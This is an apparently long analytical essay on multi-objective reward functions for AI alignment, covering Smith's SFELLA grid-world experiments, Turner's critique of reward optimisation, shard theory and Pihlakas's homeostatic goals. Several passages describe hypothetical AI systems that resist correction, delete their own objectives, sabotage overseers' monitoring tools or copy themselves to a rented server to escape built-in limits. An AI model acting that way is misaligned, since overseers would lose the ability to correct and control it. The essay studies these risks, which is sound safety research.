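Schimpf doubted that anyone could set the confidence threshold well, because confidence in an action depends on how many options there are. If three ways of tidying the kitchen are equally acceptable, a system may give each a probability of one third and stop to ask, although any of them would do. With one acceptable option and one bad one, it might be 90% confident and still be wrong about something serious. Despite this objection, Smith's proposal remains usable for occasional, well-understood conflicts. But it can't help with the cat, because neither plain addition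 nor SFELLA would flag anything to ask about.

### The soft maximin experiments

Smith and colleagues tested their functions in small grid worlds, most of them from Vamplew's 2021 side-effects study. In the Bottles worlds, an agent carries bottles from one end of a row of five squares to the other. It earns 25 for each delivery and loses 1 per step. Whenever it carries two bottles between the ends, it has a 10% chance of dropping one, and its safety objective falls while a bottle lies on the ground. In one version the agent can pick the bottle up again, and in the other the bottle breaks.

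In Doors, the agent can take a long corridor or a shortcut through two doors, which it ought to close behind it. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner, which is quick but irreversible, or push it aside, which takes longer.

The researchers also kept a true score that the agents never saw. It matched the performance reward except for a penalty at the end for lasting damage, such as 50 points for each bottle left on the ground. Each agent learned over 5,000 attempts and then made another 100 with learning switched off. The researchers repeated this procedure 100 times. The table gives the average true score during and after learning. The thresholded agent follows the lexicographic method that Vamplew and others had been using.

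| World | Plain sum | Thresholded | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.48 / 27.42 | 1.81 / 36.00 | 6.54 / 36.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.76 / 43.70 | 27.09 / 43.63 | 27.99 / 43.64 |
| Doors | −0.47 / 25.00 | 3.87 / 43.00 | 4.38 / 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 / −4.00 | 10.76 / 40.00 | −10.29 / 4.36 |

SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded agent in three worlds, but the two performed equally well by the end. In Sokoban, SFELLA did much worse than the thresholded agent, both during learning and afterwards. Simply adding the objectives worked slightly better than either approach in the unbreakable Bottles world, where mistakes are easy to undo. The thresholded agent used a threshold that suited these worlds, while Smith and colleagues did no equivalent tuning for SFELLA.

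The breakable Bottles result is the most interesting of the four because the thresholded agent became paralyzed. Early in training the agents make many random moves, so any step taken while carrying two bottles has a serious risk of breakage. The thresholded agent can't put a bottle down and won't risk walking on. In some runs it stopped improving at around attempt 2,000 and caught up only at around 4,000. SFELLA kept moving because it always gives some weight to finishing the job.

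Smith and colleagues checked this explanation by rounding SFELLA's Q-values before applying the curve, which makes SFELLA respond in jumps, more like a threshold. Rounding the safety values to the nearest whole number cut SFELLA's score in the breakable world from about 6.6 to 4.1. Rounding them to the nearest hundred cut the score to 1.4, but rounding that coarsely removes so much information that it would probably hurt any agent.

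In the experiment behind the table, they also multiplied one objective at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, expecting SFELLA to cope better than the thresholded agent. When they rescaled performance, SFELLA learned significantly better in 10 of the 16 cases and significantly worse in 5. When they rescaled safety, it did better in 6 and worse in 2, according to their table (5 and 2 in their text). In the abstract, they present this as relative robustness to changes of scale, but in the discussion they describe the same result as contrary to their hypothesis, which seems more accurate.

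Calibrating the objectives is a problem even in Sokoban, a world with one box. Multiplying the safety reward by ten, with the world, the function and the list of objectives unchanged, raised SFELLA's final score from 4.36 to 40, the best any agent achieved. In breakable Bottles, dividing the safety reward by a hundred cut SFELLA's score from 36 to 7, well below plain addition at 26. The thresholded agent also did worse when its safety rewards shrank, so this sensitivity to scale is not specific to SFELLA.

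The last experiment compared SFELLA with Rolf's own agent, MORE, in a foraging task that never ends. One tile supplied food and another drink, and collecting either used up the other. An agent that added its rewards settled on one resource. MORE and SFELLA both alternated, and over 100 runs they spent similar amounts of time on each tile.

Smith and colleagues then added a tile of gold, which the agent never uses up but has to spend food and drink to collect. When gold was worth as much per visit as food, SFELLA collected no more of it than MORE, contrary to their prediction. At sixteen times that value, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile, compared with about 40 for MORE, and ended up with slightly less food and drink. MORE visited the tile less often once the gold's value passed a certain point, because MORE's function has a ceiling and further gains add little.

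Smith and colleagues count this behaviour as a success, since they wanted an agent that accepts small losses for large gains. It also illustrates the worry about corrigibility. If "drink" stood for the agent's willingness to be switched off and "gold" for economic output, the same behaviour would look much less attractive, and nothing in the function distinguishes the two cases.

Grid worlds are useful for comparing functions that combine objectives, since a function that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to work in a complex one. Success in them is much weaker evidence that people can list the right objectives. In the Bottles, Doors and Sokoban worlds, the researchers knew what damage the true score would punish and gave the agent a safety objective that closely tracked that damage. No agent had to cope with a missing objective, and none had more than three objectives. Smith and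 colleagues describe the tests as a necessary first step, but not a comprehensive demonstration that the functions can model human preferences safely.

### Changing the list later

Smith worried about value lock-in because designers who expect to get the list of objectives wrong will want to correct it. He hoped that sufficiently abstract values would leave an agent room to revise its more specific ones. Abstract values are harder to specify, though. "Security" can survive two centuries of social change better than a rule about door locks, but designers must decide how to measure security before they can reward a robot for it.

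Vamplew and colleagues point out that preferences can change very quickly, and give climate change, animal rights and public health as examples. Multi-policy learning could handle a change in how much people care about something the agent already measures. But if its designers had left out animal welfare, the agent would have no Q-values for it and couldn't give it more weight. It would need a new reward signal and more training, much as a single-objective agent would.

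Smith and colleagues also suggest that designers might hard-wire several competing objectives so that the agent can't rewrite them into something easier to satisfy. But the same hard-wiring could stop people from repairing a bad list, unless the list includes corrigibility and gives it enough weight to override the other objectives when they count against a repair.

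## Whether the trained system would adopt the objectives it is given

Even if the designers give the household robot a complete list of rewards on sensible scales, it may learn something they didn't intend. During training, it loses comfort points whenever it makes a noise while people are asleep. It can score well by learning either to let people sleep or to keep the house quiet. Nobody can tell which it has learned until a smoke alarm goes off at night, when a robot that learned to keep the house quiet has a reason to silence the alarm.

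Inner alignment concerns whether a trained system comes to pursue the goals its designers wanted the training signal to teach. No reward signal guarantees this, so an agent with separate rewards for autonomy and happiness may not end up caring about either. The objection is not a reason to go back to a single reward, because it applies there too.

Nobody raised this objection in the comments under the 2021 essay. The closest anyone seems to have come to raising it with Smith was in 2022, in a discussion of a different method.

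### What a reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had reviewed the 2021 essay before publication, stated a strong form of the objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Turner thinks reward is unlikely to be the main motive of very capable agents, though many people expect them to be reward optimizers.

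He reasons that a reward works by making the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it was probably attending to the rubbish and the bin at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and throw it away. If the robot later discovers the button that delivers the reward, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because its training has never strengthened button-pressing and it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead of the rubbish.

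Turner concludes that designers shouldn't treat a reward function as a measure of how good each outcome is. One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but most people care more about other things.

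Part of this argument is open to challenge, because training may favour an agent that works out what will earn reward. If what earns reward often differs slightly from the task, such an agent should earn a little more than one that simply does the task. The objection to Smith's approach holds either way, because neither an agent that wants reward nor one that wants red objects has adopted the intended goal.

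Turner's argument applies less directly to the agents that Smith's team built. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Smith's agents choose actions by comparing Q-values, and in a small grid world an agent can try everything often enough to estimate those values accurately. Turner accepts that theorems guarantee reward-maximising behaviour under certain conditions, but says a real-world agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

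In a real house, a neural network would have to estimate Q-values for situations it had never encountered. If its comfort estimate actually measured how quiet the house was, SFELLA would make the robot careful to avoid noise. A separate objective for physical safety might still stop the robot from silencing the alarm. Smith's idea of using many overlapping objectives could therefore help with this problem too, provided the network doesn't make related mistakes in all its estimates.

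### Turner's answer to Smith

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner called attainable utility preservation "pointless for AGI alignment", although he was still proud of it. The method makes an agent cautious by penalising it for changing its ability to achieve other goals. The 2021 essay had cited his work on it as progress on the calibration problem. Smith asked why he now thought it pointless, suggesting that getting cautious behaviour from a system that learns from rewards might be an essential part of the solution.

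Turner replied that the method, like "any other outer objective function / reward function scheme", depends on knowing how rewards turn into stable structures inside a trained system. Penalising an agent for breaking vases achieves little in the long run unless the agent comes to care, and keeps caring, about not breaking them. He thought that if researchers knew how to bring that about, they would already have solved much of alignment and could do more exciting things than limit an agent's impact. He added that such limits would probably make an agent much less competitive.

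The first part of this answer also applies to soft maximin, which specifies how to weigh rewards but not how a system comes to value what they measure. But Turner wasn't discussing Smith's work, and he called his remarks off-the-cuff. He also rejects much of the usual reasoning that divides alignment into choosing a good objective and getting the system to adopt it. In his view, researchers should ask how to grow good ways of thinking inside the agent, and judge rewards by what they contribute to that.

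Another commenter thought "pointless" went too far, because adding the penalty would make some real systems more aligned, and a tool can be useful without solving every problem. That seems right for systems that stay in situations similar to their training. It is less reassuring for the very capable systems Smith hopes to make safe, which would meet situations they weren't trained for.

### Whether many rewards produce many values

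One possible reply draws on shard theory, which Turner and others have developed. The theory treats a person's values as many separate motives, or shards, that past rewards built and particular situations activate. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the idea, uses it to explain why most people avoid heroin even though it would be intensely rewarding. They can foresee that their other values would lose influence if they became addicted. The overview concludes that if training instils some human values in an AI alongside many strange ones, the human values could still gain some influence over what the system does.

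Smith suggested in the discussion that the brain's many primary rewards produce many competing values. In a later comment under *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, he wrote that shard theorists had sketched the broad principles fairly well, and that homeostatic regulation did much to determine which values were relevant at any time.

This makes it plausible that an agent trained on several rewards would develop several values, but they would also have to be the ones the designers intended. The number of rewards may not matter much. On Turner's account, a single reward for binning rubbish could strengthen several tendencies at once, and so give an agent many values. An agent trained on five rewards could still end up with none of the values its designers had in mind.

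Good values might also fail to last. A commenter under the overview, apparently Byrnes, warned that an AI system with conflicting desires might make itself more coherent by erasing some of them, perhaps including those that concern human flourishing. People similarly try to lose their taste for junk food. The commenter thought that giving the system a strong preference against erasing its desires was promising, but expected this to be harder than training an ordinary preference. Trainers can guess what a system is thinking about when it is looking at an object and reward it accordingly, but they would probably need powerful interpretability tools to know what to reward when it is reflecting on its own preferences.

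### Switching off an objective

Smith and colleagues had already listed a similar problem as unresolved in their 2021 essay. An agent whose objectives conflict strongly may be able to increase its expected reward by changing or removing one of them.

Whether the system has this incentive depends on how it evaluates the change. Suppose the household robot can delete its comfort objective. If it evaluates the deletion by its present objectives, it predicts that it will then vacuum at dawn and lose 2 points of comfort, for an SFELLA total of −4.60. Keeping the objective and quietly laying the table scores 1.39, so the robot keeps it. If it instead evaluates the deletion by the scores it will record afterward, comfort will always be 0 and vacuuming will score 1.79, so the robot deletes the objective.

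A curve that weighs losses heavily can make this incentive much stronger. If the robot can't avoid a comfort score of −5, deleting the objective raises its total score by 5 points under plain addition and by about 147 under SFELLA.

A commenter, apparently the AI safety researcher Koen Holtman, replied that self-modification incentives become "kind of trivial" to manage if designers can add reward terms based on physical sensors. For example, they could install a sensor that detects when the comfort objective is off, and subtract 3 points on a separate objective whenever it is. SFELLA turns that into a loss of about 19, so deleting the comfort objective and vacuuming would now score about −17. Without sensors, the commenter thought, solutions were still possible but more complex and less robust to learning errors.

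The suggestion seems workable for an agent that maximises its recorded reward and can't tamper with the sensor. But it doesn't resolve the inner alignment objection, because the sensor term is another reward, and the robot might learn only to avoid triggering the sensor.

If Turner is right about what training produces, some agents won't have the incentive to delete an objective. A robot that cares about people's sleep can foresee that deleting the comfort objective would lead it to wake them, so it has a reason to keep it. Unfortunately, a robot that cares about quiet has the same kind of reason to resist designers who try to correct it.

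### Reading and editing a system's values

If designers can't be sure what a system has learned, they could try to inspect it, and Byrnes gave this as one of his two reasons for keeping the values separate. Suppose an AI system is considering a change to its own thinking, which might be a harmless improvement or part of a plan to sabotage its overseers' monitoring tools. A single value would show only that the system rates the change highly, while separate values would show which reward it expects to gain, such as the reward for following yesterday's command or last week's.

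Under the proposal in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, designers could also drop a reward they regretted from the total, but the policy, which suggests thoughts and actions, would not change at first. Byrnes compares the result to a person who suddenly stops caring about being admired. Jokes would still occur to this person, who might tell a few out of habit, but telling one would seem unappealing whenever they stopped to think about it. Byrnes thinks this is probably enough for the idea to serve as one part of a control system, because an AI system is mainly dangerous when it comes up with clever new plans, and it would almost certainly evaluate those before acting on them. He expects separate values to increase the computation needed by a few percent, whereas separate policies would increase it several-fold.

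This reply comes closest to answering the objection, because it would give people some evidence about what drives a system's decisions. But the evidence is limited because each entry is the system's own prediction of a reward. The robot's comfort entry would look the same throughout training whether the robot was tracking sleep or quiet. Editing the values also works only if the system uses them when it acts. Smith's agents do, but many policy gradient systems use value estimates only to guide training, so changing the estimates would not immediately redirect those systems. Byrnes claims only that the idea would help "on the margin".

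### Goals with a target

Pihlakas has looked for safety in the shape of the objectives. In January 2025, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he argued that many objectives should have a target, with penalties for both too little and too much. One simple version gives the agent this score:

−[w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …]

Here x is the current level of an objective, t is its target and w is its weight. If the target is 100 paperclips and the weight is 1, then 99 and 101 both score −1, and 200 scores −10,000. Once the agent is close to all its targets, it gains little from further effort and can rest. Pihlakas also expects the agent to accept correction more readily, because it assumes from the start that its targets may change.

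Giving a system bounded objectives would not ensure that it adopts them. But if the goals it did adopt were also bounded, errors in them might do less damage, since the system would have less reason to pursue the wrong goals to extremes.

A commenter under the post doubted that the moderation would last. The commenter described an AI system that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny increase in certainty, but it could rent a server, copy itself and remove the code that makes the copy lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the probability of having the right number from 99.99% to 99.9999%. The commenter thought that having other objectives made no difference, because the original could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

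Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and added that people might build a strongly optimising agent out of laziness too. He considers homeostasis only one of several properties that a safe system needs. But he disputed the assumption that making the copy would have no downside for the original. The original would be accountable for whatever the copy did, and might care about harm to its other objectives before launching it. A properly built copy would also respect those objectives and recognise that walls bring diminishing returns. A request for 100 paperclips also doesn't usually mean that 100 must stay in the bin forever, because somebody may come to collect them.

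His strongest point seems to be that building the fortress could harm the agent's other objectives. Under the squared penalty, a 0.01% chance of losing all 100 paperclips carries an expected penalty of 1, which the fortress would reduce to 0.01. Even with a bounded goal, the agent therefore has a motive to build it, about as strong as its motive to correct an error of one paperclip. It will hold back if it expects more than 0.99 points of harm to its other objectives, but only if it has adopted those objectives and their scales are right. Pihlakas's description of a properly built copy doesn't explain why the original would build it properly.

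Another commenter liked the design for agents that have roughly human ability, work at roughly human speed and can't make large numbers of copies of themselves. That restriction avoids much of the objection but excludes the most capable systems. Someone else suggested giving the system five quite different tasks in each training episode and requiring it to divide its time among them, so that it might learn to move on once it had done a task well enough. The suggestion is untested, but it addresses how a system might acquire the habit of balancing its goals.

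Pihlakas's later research agenda, published in December 2025, proposes training AI systems on two kinds of concave utility functions. Objectives with a natural limit would have targets, and open-ended ones, such as money, would have diminishing returns. He acknowledges that standard models and training methods may be poorly suited to learning these trade-offs, so the agenda includes tests to measure the difficulty and a search for better methods.

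### What language models do over long runs

Pihlakas and Sruthi Susan Kuriakose have already run some of those tests in *BioBlue* (2025), which put language models in charge of simple simulated systems for many steps. Depending on the task, the models had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it, keep one or several quantities near their targets, or balance open-ended objectives with diminishing returns. The feedback reported each objective openly, so the models didn't have to guess what mattered.

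The models often behaved sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the objectives. Then some began to ignore the targets and keep increasing a quantity, or to pursue one objective and neglect the rest. Others fell into repeating patterns that seemed to copy their own earlier moves. Once a model had gone wrong, it usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures emerged reliably after a competent start. But an earlier account of the work, with Shruti Datta Gupta, describes them as randomly triggered and mentions trials that succeeded to the end.

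The earlier account also suggests that the models' underlying mechanisms are still biased towards a single, unbounded objective. Behaviour alone can't establish this, because a model that keeps raising a quantity may have learned in training that more is usually better, or it may be continuing a pattern in the long record of its own actions. One way to separate these explanations would be to clear the record when the failure begins and let the same model continue from the same state. If it went back to balancing the objectives, the record would be the more likely cause. In June 2025, Pihlakas proposed studying the failures further with black-box methods, which examine a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

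The BioBlue results show that a system can understand several objectives, act on them for a while and then stop doing so. They don't test Smith's design, because the models received their objectives as instructions and were not trained on a separate reward for each.
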